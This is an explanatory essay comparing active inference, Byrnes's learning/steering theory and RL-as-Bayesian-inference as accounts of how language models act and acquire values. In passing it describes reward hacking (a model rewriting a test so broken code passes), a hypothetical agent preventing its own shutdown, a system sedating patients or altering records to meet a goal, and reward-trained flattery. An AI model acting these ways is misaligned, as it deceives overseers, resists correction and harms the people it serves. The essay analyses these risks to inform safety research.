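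People need more than prediction to act. When a man predicts how his friend will finish a sentence, his brain is predicting sounds. To say the words himself, he has to send commands to his larynx and mouth, and Byrnes points out in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that there is no simple way to convert the predicted sounds into those commands. People do imitate each other, but Byrnes thinks they do so because they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward signals in the brain. You might take up skateboarding because someone you admire has started, or avoid it because someone you despise has. A base model can continue a text in either person's style without any such motive.

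Part of this is compatible with active inference. Predicting a friend's words would not make a listener say them, because the listener predicts the sound of the friend's voice, not the feeling of speaking in their own throat. The two accounts differ on what moves the larynx. According to active inference, the brain predicts the sensations of speaking and the muscles make the prediction true. According to Byrnes, the brain chooses a command based on what it has learned from past rewards, and predictions only inform the choice. A language model's way of producing text is therefore a simplified version of human action if active inference is right, or something brains don't do at all if Byrnes is right.

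This affects what we can infer from a model's behaviour. If a neighbour says "I'm so sorry for your loss", we can usually assume she wants to comfort us, or at least be polite. If Byrnes is right, a base model could write the same sentence without having anything like that motive, because letters of condolence contain such sentences. If active inference is right, predicting a sentence and intending to say it are more closely related, although the theory still has to explain why the neighbour's brain predicts kind words and not rude ones.

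The evidence from neuroscience doesn't settle the matter. *Doing and Feeling*, a discussion of theories that link hearing speech to producing it, notes that motor areas are active when people listen. But people with damage to these areas can still perceive speech, so the areas may help only when the speech is noisy or ambiguous. That fits Byrnes's view that people can predict speech without the system that produces it, but it leaves open how that system works. Rao and colleagues describe recordings from mice in which almost every part of the cortex, including the "sensory" parts, reflected an upcoming movement. In most of the regions they imaged, researchers could detect the movement 25 milliseconds before it began. We would expect this if active inference were correct, but also if a separate system chose the movement and informed the rest of the brain.

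Byrnes's contrast fits base models best, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, but he still attributes about 99% of current models' skilful behaviour to imitation. In a partly invented example, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after reinforcement learning. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten in that improvement, but reinforcement learning turns a model that almost never finds the proof into one that often does. Byrnes also accepts that imitation could matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning.

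### The missing path from action to perception

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) describe language models as unusual active inference systems. They disagree with Pezzulo and colleagues, who see a fundamental difference between organisms that act and AI systems that learn passively. A chatbot's outputs already change the world when people publish them, carry out the plans in them, feed them into other software or pick up ideas from them. Kulveit and colleagues count every token in a conversation as a tiny action.

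What they thought was missing was a path back. When you move your hand, you see the result at once, and your brain can learn from it. When a chatbot's answer changed a web page in 2023, nothing returned to the chatbot's weights, and developers trained a new generation only about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways to close this loop, each tighter than the one before:

1. People publish a model's outputs, and developers train the next model on them.
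2. Developers fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
3. A model learns continuously, with its outputs and the users' replies updating its weights.

They expected commercial pressure to push developers in this direction, since customers want models that adapt quickly and work independently. They also forecast that models would become more aware of themselves and would develop a drive to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

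In the thought experiment that accompanies the forecast about self-awareness, all you can see is the video from dozens of security cameras in the building you are in. You could learn the building's layout without knowing which person on the screens was you, but you could find out immediately by waving your hand. Filan suggests looking for the person at a desk full of monitors instead. Kulveit agrees that methods like this can work, but expects them to be slower and less reliable than acting.

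Kulveit also mentions that models from other companies often called themselves ChatGPT, presumably because the internet contained so much text by and about ChatGPT. This supports the claim that published text can shape how a model describes itself, but these models were wrong about who they were, like someone who sees a stranger wave on one of the screens and concludes that he is the stranger. The section on findings from human psychology covers better tests of self-knowledge.

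### Which loops exist in 2026?

The fastest loop runs within the context window, where every token a model writes becomes part of its input. Filan asks why this isn't enough to close the loop. Kulveit replies that it sort of is, but compares it to a short-term memory that is never stored. A model forms most of its understanding of the world in pretraining, when its outputs don't affect the text it sees next. Kulveit suspects that this makes it hard for the model to learn causes properly later.

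Tools make this loop more informative. If a model writes a program, runs it and reads an error message, it gets information that was not in its own output. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) write that tools define the "bodies" of such agents. But they also compare a language model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

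Reinforcement learning with tools changes a model's weights. A model attempts a programming task, runs its code, reads the results and tries again, and training reinforces these steps if the final program works. The results of the model's actions therefore shape what it learns, although the world it acts in may be only a small test environment. This training usually ends before the model is released to the public, whereas an animal goes on learning. The score also depends on whether the program works, not on whether the model predicted what would happen. So models do learn to act this way, but Kulveit and colleagues had in mind a different route, in which the aim is to reduce prediction error.

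The loop through published text is much slower. Model-written text enters later training data unless developers filter it out, but it is mixed with text from people and other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that successive models would have to be similar enough to "self-identify" with each other for us to treat them as one system that perceives the results of its own actions.

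Language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and then faced ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. It could keep only the files it had written during practice, such as notes and code.

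GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts from a conveyor onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes got into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a less formal experiment with a real arm. An OpenAI employee gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy, and after five iterations its painting was remarkably good.

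These models act, see what happened and do better next time, which is what Kulveit and colleagues thought was missing. But practising the piano changes a person's synapses. In the humanoid test, the model could carry its improvement forward only in files, and each scored attempt began with a fresh run of the model and a copy of those files.

Google DeepMind instead uses a specialised robot model, which Parada (2026) introduces in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as a "vision-language-action model". The Chinese outlet Phoenix Tech reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded in 96% of attempts, but Google did not disclose how many attempts there were.

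Barandiaran and Almendros argue that letting a language model act and perceive the results would not be enough to make it an autonomous agent. One of their conditions is that an agent must be a product of its own activity. An animal's continued existence depends on what it does, since it dies if it stops eating, whereas a model stays the same even if it drops every dish it handles. They also argue that language models do not generate their own goals and only partly initiate their interactions with the world.

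### Do models try to make the world predictable?

Ordinary pretraining does not reward a model for changing its data, because each update lowers the loss on text that already exists. Suppose a change to the weights would lead people to write more predictable text next year. That effect would not lower the loss on this year's text, so training would not favour the change.

Even so, predictions can change the world that later predictions are about. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, and Kulveit and colleagues mention it as one way to understand the effects of language models. Suppose a newspaper forecasts attendance at a town festival. Two thousand people come whatever the paper prints, and a forecast attracts half as many extra people as the number it gives. In thousands,

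attendance = 2 + forecast / 2

The newspaper first forecasts an attendance of 0, and 2,000 people come. Each year after that, it prints the previous year's attendance as its forecast. It forecasts 2,000 and 3,000 come, then it forecasts 3,000 and 3,500 come. Attendance keeps approaching 4,000, the only number at which the forecast and the attendance agree. The festival nearly doubles in size and the forecasts become almost perfect, even though the newspaper only copies last year's figure and never tries to make its predictions come true.

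A feedback loop that pulls the world towards a model's predictions is therefore not evidence of a drive. To find one, we need a case where aiming for predictability leads somewhere else. Suppose the extra visitors decide at the last minute, depending on the weather, so that larger forecasts make attendance more erratic. If the variance of attendance equals the forecast, the expected squared error is

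(2 + forecast / 2 − forecast)² + forecast

The first part comes from a forecast that is too high or too low on average, and the second from the weather.

| Forecast | Average attendance | Error from a wrong average | Error from the weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the newspaper has enough data to average out the weather, repeated updating still leads to a forecast of 4,000. A forecaster that accounted for its own influence and minimized its error would print 2,000 every year, even knowing that 3,000 people would come on average. Its forecast would be 1,000 too low on average, but printing it would keep the size of the crowd steadier.

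A language model with a real drive to make the world predictable would make similar sacrifices. It might steer users towards stock questions, which are easier to predict, even when an unusual question would help them more. This steering should disappear if developers trained the model in the same way but cut the connection between its outputs and its later inputs. Without that comparison, the steering would have too many other possible explanations. Evaluators might have rewarded tidy conversations, for example. Base models sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence, which makes every following token easy to predict, but they may do this because repetitive text in the training data tends to keep repeating.

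Kulveit and colleagues inferred the drive from theory but did not test for it, and no one seems to have clearly demonstrated it in a language model since. The drive could still develop. If writing habits that people copy widely end up in the next model's training data, and other habits disappear, the copied ones will survive even if no training step is designed to spread them. Natural selection works like this, but over far more generations than language models have had.

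Reinforcement learning gives a model a more direct incentive to change the world, because the reward depends on what its actions do. But the incentive is to get a high score. A model that rewrites a test so that its broken program passes has changed its environment to raise its score, and may not have made that environment any more predictable. If developers rewarded a model for predicting its own future inputs, the incentive to score well would also be an incentive to make those inputs predictable. Such a model would be a good one to test for the drive that Kulveit and colleagues forecast.

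### Separating the world model from the choice of action

Rao and colleagues don't think that adding tools or rewards to a language model is enough. They call its outputs "pseudo-actions" and propose a different design based on active predictive coding, a theory of the cortex. According to this theory, each area of the cortex computes two functions:

next state = f(current state, action)

action = π(current state, task)

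The function f is a world model that predicts what an action will lead to, and the function π is a policy that chooses the action. The brain can imagine a sequence of actions before it moves by feeding each function's output into the other. During a real movement, motor areas send the rest of the brain an "efference copy", a signal of what the body is about to do, which the brain uses to predict the result and compare that prediction with what happens. This theory belongs to the predictive processing family, but it is closer to Byrnes's account than to active inference in giving prediction and the choice of action to separate networks.

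A shopper who has learned how avocados feel when she presses them can use that knowledge to find a soft one for tonight or a firm one for Saturday. Her world model stays the same, and only her policy, the way she chooses actions, has to change. Rao and colleagues report that keeping the two separate made it easier to reuse a world model for new tasks. In a language model after reinforcement learning, the same probabilities serve as both world model and policy. A high probability for "This avocado is ripe" could therefore result from the evidence or from evaluators' preference for cheerful answers.

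A language model also has no built-in efference copy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that its outputs become inputs, and compare this to delusions of control, in which people feel that someone else is causing their movements. Chat software now usually marks which turns belong to the model, but if a developer inserts a sentence into one of those turns, the model receives the same tokens as if it had written the sentence itself.

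Rao and colleagues suggest two ways to build their design. A language model could become one prediction network alongside others for vision and touch, with a policy network controlling which tokens it produces. Or developers could leave an existing language model unchanged for conversation and high-level reasoning, and use separate world models and policies for the physical world.

Rao and colleagues support the proposal with a list of failures, some of which are now less convincing. They write that models fail at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, which people solve "effortlessly". *The Illusion of Thinking*, a well-known Apple study that Barandiaran and Almendros discuss, reported failures on puzzles of this kind. Later analyses attributed much of the failure to how the researchers ran the tests and to limits on answer length. A tower of 15 discs takes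 at least 32,767 moves, so a model that has to list them all can run out of space even if its method is correct. Few people would find a tower of that size effortless either. Rao and colleagues also cite poor results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of finding the rule behind a few examples, and on PlanBench, a test of planning. Those results come from models of 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

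The claim that language models lack a grasp of the physical world is easier to check, because people have since used them to control robots. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) on tests by the robotics company XDOF, which had models operate a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. It also improved at tasks that depend on simple physics, such as tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl.

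According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models now hold the top two places in an index of robot control, ahead of every system whose architecture was designed for robots. This counts against the idea that a language model should leave dealing with the physical world to other networks. It doesn't show that Rao and colleagues' design would be worse. A robot that fails at more than half of its tasks could well benefit from a better world model, and the leading models may already have learned something like one.

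In Google's robot at Mercedes-Benz, one model kept track of the overall job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. This resembles another part of Rao and colleagues' proposal, a hierarchy in which higher levels handle longer stretches of time. But the robot's design separates planning from movement, whereas Rao and colleagues want to separate predicting what an action will do from deciding whether to do it.

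## Where do wants come from in a system that predicts?

Every sensation is easy to predict in a dark, silent room. If brains only tried to reduce their prediction errors, people should look for such a room and stay in it. They don't, and philosophers call this the dark room problem. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the idea to David Mumford, who in 1992 compared perfect prediction to nirvana, a state in which nothing surprises you. Later critics used the idea as an objection, which Mumford had not intended.

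If people's goals come from prediction alone, a language model trained to predict might acquire goals in the same way. If brains need something besides prediction to form goals, the fact that a model predicts is no evidence about whether it wants anything, or what it wants.

### Built-in expectations

The standard reply is that people expect to be fed, warm and safe, so a dark room would soon surprise them. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation, in which Friston distinguishes how much a signal varies from how improbable it is under an animal's own model. Signals in the room hardly vary, but if a person's model gives going two days without food a probability of 1 in 1,000, two days there without food would produce about 10 bits of surprisal. On Friston's account, animals that live in caves stay there because evolution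 has given them models that predict living there.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the problem a "misapprehension" about the word "surprise". It gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of prior beliefs that natural selection could have built in.

Thornton, the information theorist, worries that this explanation is circular. If he arrives at a football match and finds the players running around the edge of the pitch, he can reduce his surprise by deciding that he is at an athletics meeting. But how surprising anything is depends on the interpretation he starts with, so surprise reduction can't also explain where that first interpretation came from. An animal with no expectations should go to the dark room, but if theorists may give it whatever expectations fit its behaviour, the claim that it avoids surprise is true by definition.

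Friston accepts the tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. He adds that evolution and learning also shape the model, which gives an account of where expectations come from. Clark, the philosopher, largely agrees with him but finds the principle "a little bit too accommodating" because it is compatible with so many possible ways of life.

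The reply shows that minimising surprise is compatible with leaving the room, but it explains the leaving by what the animal expects. A person and a cave beetle could both minimise surprise, and the person would leave while the beetle stayed, because they expect different things. Lundh gives the same reply to a recent version of the objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, and concludes that what an animal minimises has to be worked out case by case. Working out what a particular predictor will do therefore requires finding out what it expects, and why.

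### Are these expectations really desires?

Critics answer that an expectation of being fed is a desire if it makes an animal look for food. The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the dark room problem in 2020. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, endorses their argument that a theory with "no desires, no drives, no reward signals" struggles to explain obvious facts about motivation.

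Some defenders of predictive processing say that desires and predictions are essentially the same. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry, and so expects itself to press. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that beliefs and desires work in opposite ways, since an animal should revise a belief that doesn't match the world but should change the world when it doesn't match a desire.

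One state can't easily serve as both a belief and a desire. In the previous section's example, a muscle moves only if the brain gives its prediction much more precision than the signal that the muscle has not moved yet. A prediction with that much weight is a poor record of where the arm is now. Yet people can watch their hand as they reach and correct the movement if something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not separate beliefs from desires, but they doubt that this is true of every level. They also point to addiction, in which people can expect a drug to be unpleasant and still feel a strong compulsion to take it.

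Treating desires as predictions also makes it hard to explain how values change. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum describe Klein's argument about a woman who predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". For this prediction to make her drink, it has to resist contrary evidence. Otherwise, going thirsty on a long walk might convince her that she doesn't drink when thirsty. But if she learns that the tap water is contaminated, the prediction ought to change at once. Her brain could store an exception for contaminated water, but it would need others for salt water, other people's water and every other situation in which she shouldn't drink. If desires are separate from beliefs, she can simply value tap water less.

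Clark has replied that a desire is a prediction of what we would observe if we acted, and that its precision determines how strongly it moves us. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) use "first priors" for predictions that take priority over others in the hierarchy. Krupnik (2025) argues in *Born to act* that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary, because desire is a chain of inferences that starts from the agent's emotional state and ends with how much weight to give each possible course of action.

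These proposals may be right about how brains implement desires. But something other than the general aim of reducing error still has to determine which predictions get priority, for example those of food rather than darkness.

### Preferences in the equations

Newer versions of active inference put the preferences in a separate place. Junker and colleagues trace the change to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, which introduced expected free energy. The free energy in the first section of the report measures how well a belief fits data that have already arrived. Expected free energy instead scores a plan by what the agent thinks will happen if it follows the plan:

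G(plan) = −E[ log P(o | C) ] − E[ information gain ]

Here o is an observation that the plan might lead to, E is the average over the outcomes the agent considers possible, and C is the agent's preferences. P(o | C), the prior preference, is written like an ordinary probability but is high for observations the agent is set up to seek. Information gain is how far the observation would shift the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of the world. The agent is most likely to choose the plan with the lowest G, so it favours plans that lead to preferred observations and plans from which it would learn.

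For example, suppose an animal in a dark burrow thinks there is a 50% chance that the berries outside are ripe. If it stays, it will certainly be hungry and learn nothing. If it goes out, it will eat if the berries are ripe, and it will gain 1 bit of information by finding out whether they are. If its prior preference is 0.9 for being fed and 0.1 for being hungry, staying has a G of −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32. Going out has a preference term of 1.74, the average of 0.15 for being fed and 3.32 for being hungry. Subtracting the 1 bit of information gives a G of 0.74.

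| Prior preference for being fed | G if it stays | G if it goes out | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.32 | 0.74 | Go out |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Go out |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.74 | Stay |

The animal in the middle row has no preference between being fed and being hungry, and goes out only because it is curious. The animal in the last row has the same beliefs about the berries and uses the same formula as the others, but it stays in the dark.

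An advantage of the theory is that the information-gain term comes with the formula. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) notes that earlier researchers often added such a term by hand to make agents explore. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) identifies the term as an especially clear difference from standard models of decisions under uncertainty. But curiosity doesn't make an animal prefer food to hunger, so that preference has to come from C.

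In the usual software for these models, table A holds what the agent expects to observe in each state of the world, table B holds how its actions change those states, and table C holds its preferences. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives in a place where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. They conclude that C in effect contains desires, even though Friston and others describe preferred outcomes as things the agent expects. In this mathematics, a "belief" is just a probability distribution, which can act as a belief or a desire depending on its place in the system.

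*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) likewise finds that choosing an agent's preferences, C, amounts to designing a reward function, and that pursuing goals does not follow from minimising free energy alone. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar point about what the minimum represents. An agent that minimises free energy ends up with an accurate model, and if it has preferences, it also brings about the outcomes it prefers. A person in a laboratory can judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting without caring about the answer.

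Pretraining a language model is closer to the dots task, since it includes no table of observations that the model should try to bring about. A base model could still develop its own goals as a side effect of training. But active inference gives no reason to expect this, since even in that theory goals have to be added separately.

### Does wanting need a living body?

One proposal is that people's wants come from the body. Through interoception, the brain senses and predicts the body's internal state, and some of these predictions work as set points. If body temperature falls below 37°C, the brain keeps predicting 37, and the person shivers or puts on a coat. The brain also regulates the body in advance of need, which is called allostasis. For example, blood pressure rises as we stand up, which stops us from fainting. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*,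 argues that the brain uses predictions about the outside world mainly to find out what is there and predictions about the body mainly to control it, and that this may be why emotions feel good or bad. The regulation continues down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. Seth therefore suspects that only living things can feel. Just as simulating a rainstorm makes nothing wet, he suspects that simulating this process on a computer would not be enough to produce feeling.

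If Seth is right, a language model could pursue goals without anything feeling good or bad to it, so it could not suffer, and the most familiar reason for giving it moral status would not apply. Functionalists reply that feeling depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, so a machine that regulated itself in the right way could feel. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical blog post, collects further objections, not all from functionalists. Matthias Michel points out that people keep breathing under general anaesthesia, so regulating a body doesn't by itself distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could maintain itself as living things do, and Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, also doubts that most of the properties Seth discusses are unique to life. The post adds that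 a system might have moral status without being conscious. These objections weaken the case that feeling requires life, but they are not evidence that today's models feel anything, and a chatbot has no body temperature or blood sugar to regulate.

### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating

A system without a body can still have preferences in the weaker sense that it ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking. The agents in the burrow example need only a table of numbers to do this. The nearest equivalent in language models is the reward in reinforcement learning, and one common form of this training has almost the same mathematics as active inference.

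Suppose a user shows a chatbot a mediocre poem. The base model would call it dull with probability 0.7, promising with probability 0.2 and a masterpiece with probability 0.1. The evaluators like praise, so they give these answers rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If training only maximises the average reward, the best policy is to call every such poem a masterpiece.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured exactly what people want, because giving any probability to the second-best answer would lower the average reward. In practice, models trained this way produce less fluent and more repetitive text.

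Developers can prevent the collapse by penalising the model for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises

average reward − b × KL(p, p₀)

where p₀ stands for the base model's probabilities and p for the new ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/p₀) under the new probabilities, which is zero when the two models agree. The number b sets how expensive it is to differ. The best possible p is

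p(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for answer x, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With b = 1, the calculation for the poem is as follows.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Promising | 0.2 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Masterpiece | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

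Dividing each entry in the fourth column by the column's total, 1.98, gives the last column. After the penalty, the new mixture scores 0.68. The unchanged base model scores 0.40, and a model that always outputs "masterpiece" scores −0.30, because its penalty of 2.30 exceeds its reward of 2. If b is 0.5, moving away from the base model is penalized less, and the probability of "masterpiece" rises to 0.71. If b is 2, it is only 0.21.

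This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior probability on new evidence. A doctor might give three illnesses prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If a test result is 2.7 times as likely under the second illness as under the first, and 7.4 times as likely under the third, the updated probabilities are about 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37.

Maximising the penalised objective is also the same as minimising free energy. In the free energy formula, the new model replaces the current belief Q(h), the base model replaces the prior P(h), and exp(r/b) replaces P(d | h), the probability of the data. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for whole sequences of an agent's states. The objective equals a constant minus b times the divergence between the trained system and the Bayesian answer, so it is highest when the two are identical.

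Korbak and colleagues think the training is better understood this way than as a search for reward. Maximising reward without the penalty makes models degenerate, while some methods that bring a model close to a target distribution work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They note that active inference also treats an agent as a generative model that moves towards a distribution representing desired behaviour.

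The parallel has limits. Unlike the doctor's test result, which is evidence about the patient, the reward for "masterpiece" is not evidence about the poem. The Bayesian reading treats it as evidence about which answers suit the evaluators' taste. The penalised objective also has no separate term for information gain, so it corresponds to only part of expected free energy.

Real training also only approximates the ideal solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicitly penalizing divergence from the base model often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has diverged by a certain amount. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some experimental regularities, such as why reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the divergence.

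Even where the parallel is exact, it doesn't determine what a system values, because the formula works with any reward. If different evaluators prefer frankness and give the three answers rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the new probabilities are 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. The first chatbot now flatters and the second criticizes sternly, yet both are exact Bayesian updates of the same base model. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) likewise shows that any reinforcement learning agent that meets the theory's assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some set of preferences, so describing an agent in these terms doesn't narrow down what it prefers.

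The base model also affects the outcome. If it gives one answer a probability of one in a million and is nearly certain to give another, the first needs a reward about 14 × b higher to become as likely as the second. A trained model's behaviour therefore depends on both human writing and human judgements. The next section compares these with the sources of people's values, including innate social drives.

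We also can't tell from the formula whether the model contains anything like the table C. The reward is part of the training software, and the model that users talk to normally has no access to it. Training leaves the model with a changed set of probabilities. A model might call the poem a masterpiece because it represents the user's pleasure and aims for it, or because training strengthened a habit of praising poems. Either could produce 0.37 for this poem, but they would lead to different responses in new situations, for instance if a user said that praise made her anxious.

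### Would explicit preferences make AI safer?

Some researchers think that AI based on active inference would be safer because its preferences are written down. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* calls the theory "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making", on the grounds that a user can encode an agent's goals in its world model. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) says that including preferences in the generative model is an advantage because engineers then need no separate reward function.

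Keeping preferences apart from beliefs could help engineers find faults. If a robot nurse gives the wrong drug, they could check whether it misjudged the patient's condition or had the wrong goal. This is harder with a language model trained by reinforcement learning, because the model does not keep the two apart.

But a goal that is easy to read can still be wrong, because choosing preferences amounts to designing a reward function and has the same familiar problems. Suppose the hospital from the section on grounding writes that its system should prefer to observe pain scores of zero. The system could satisfy this preference by sedating patients until they stop reporting pain, or by changing the records. An accurate world model would not rule out either method, and would help the system predict that both would work.

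*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) makes a more ambitious proposal, that an AI system learn a person's own model of how things should go and act in ways that this model makes probable. It defines well-being at a given moment as log P(d), the log probability of what the person observes under their model, and harm as the negative of this. A woman who has had back pain for years may expect to wake up with it tomorrow. If P describes what she thinks will happen, a morning without pain counts as harm. If P describes what she thinks should happen, the definition makes more sense, but the AI has to learn what she wants separately from what she expects, which is the distinction that critics of the dark room reply had asked for.

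The same paper argues that expected free energy encourages caution, because an agent will look for information when it is uncertain. Whether looking for information is cautious depends on how the agent can get it. An agent that is unsure whether a painkiller works could learn a lot by withholding it from some patients, and only a strong enough preference against their pain would stop it.

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) suggests that the drive to minimise surprise also makes agents more responsive to correction. This might be true of an agent that expects people to correct it and prefers to cooperate. But active inference also allows for an agent with a strong prior preference for finishing its task. That agent would find being switched off very surprising, and it could reduce that surprise by preventing the shutdown.

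Wen acknowledges that the tables of numerical preferences in the usual designs are hard to scale up and, in a complex environment, no easier to interpret than the weights of a neural network. Wen proposes writing the beliefs and preferences in plain language and having a language model work with them. Several agents would form a hierarchy, with human values at the top and each agent passing preferences to those below it.

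Such preferences would be easier for people to read. But a language model would have to work out what "avoid harm" means in a particular case and estimate how well each plan satisfies it. Its weights are as hard to interpret as before, and they come from the same pretraining and post-training that the design was supposed to improve on. If post-training has trained the model to flatter people, it may rate flattering a patient as a way to avoid harm.

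Wen proposes to test the design on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that require finding the rule that changes one grid of coloured squares into another. The puzzles could test whether the agents reason well and whether their written beliefs match what they do, but they offer few opportunities to hurt anyone or resist correction. Because developers already give language-model agents written goals, a better test would give the same goals to an ordinary agent and to one that ranks its plans by expected free energy, in tasks where cheating or avoiding shutdown would help, and compare how often each does so.

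## Does the way people acquire values tell us how models acquire theirs?

A prior preference or a reward can favour anything, so what a person or a model ends up valuing depends on where that preference or reward comes from. In people, genes and culture both seem to contribute. A language model has no genes, but its training data includes a great deal of what people write about right and wrong.

Value acquisition is the process by which a person or model comes to have its own values. It differs from value learning, the task of getting an AI system to work out what people value. A model might describe a person's values perfectly without sharing them, just as a con man can learn what his victims care about without caring about it himself.

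### A learner and a teacher in one brain

Steven Byrnes, who sees a sharp difference between how people and models turn predictions into actions, divides the brain into a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem". *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, explains and defends this theory. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It can do little useful at birth, but it gradually builds a model of the world and makes plans. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, changes much less during life. It supplies rewards for things like food and warmth, as well as play, exploration and social bonds. The learning subsystems of squirrels and people have much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other because their steering subsystems reward different things.

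Predictive processing could be right about the learning subsystem and still leave out where wants come from. But the steering subsystem has a problem of its own. The essay describes the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist you admire. Evolution could not have built in the concept of a scientist, so how does an innate reaction know when to start? Byrnes proposes that the brain contains circuits called Thought Assessors, which work roughly like this:

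1. The steering subsystem reacts to something simple that it can detect by itself, such as a threatening movement.
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict that reaction.
3. Connections from neurons that help with the prediction survive, and the others weaken.
4. Eventually a thought can set off the reaction, even if the thought involves concepts that didn't exist when the reaction evolved.

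The brain may have hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, circuits that each predict a different reaction, such as crying or goosebumps. A baby laughs when a tickle seems slightly dangerous but everything else seems safe. On this account, an adult laughs at a joke about an awkward dinner because a Thought Assessor has learned to recognise the same mixture of threat and safety in more abstract situations.

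Songbirds provide some of the best evidence that a brain can teach itself in this way. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to the memory or further from it, and this feedback stops when the bird sings to a mate. So a brain can reward itself for meeting a standard it has learned, without anyone else judging the result. Researchers have also found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and company attractive. However, none of these experiments tests whether Thought Assessors teach children to be honest, and the essay acknowledges that the theory's biological details are incomplete.

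### How might a child and a model learn honesty?

Suppose a four-year-old breaks a vase and blames the cat. Her father finds out and upsets her with his angry face and voice. If Byrnes is right, a Thought Assessor starts to predict that feeling from what she was thinking beforehand. Later she comes to admire her grandmother, who never lies, and feels proud when she imagines her grandmother's approval. Eventually, the thought of lying may feel bad even when nobody could find out.

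She could also learn to lie better. The thoughts "I'm lying" and "I'm going to get caught" both came before her father's anger, and her brain can't learn from one incident which of them to treat as bad. Many people seem to learn to treat both as somewhat bad.

A model goes through different stages.

| Stage of training | What the model could learn about honesty |
|---|---|
| Prediction of human text | What honesty is, and how honest people and liars write |
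| Fine-tuning on example answers | To write as an honest assistant would |
| Reward from human raters | To give answers that raters consider honest and helpful |
| Reward from automatic checks | To give answers that pass, however it reached them |

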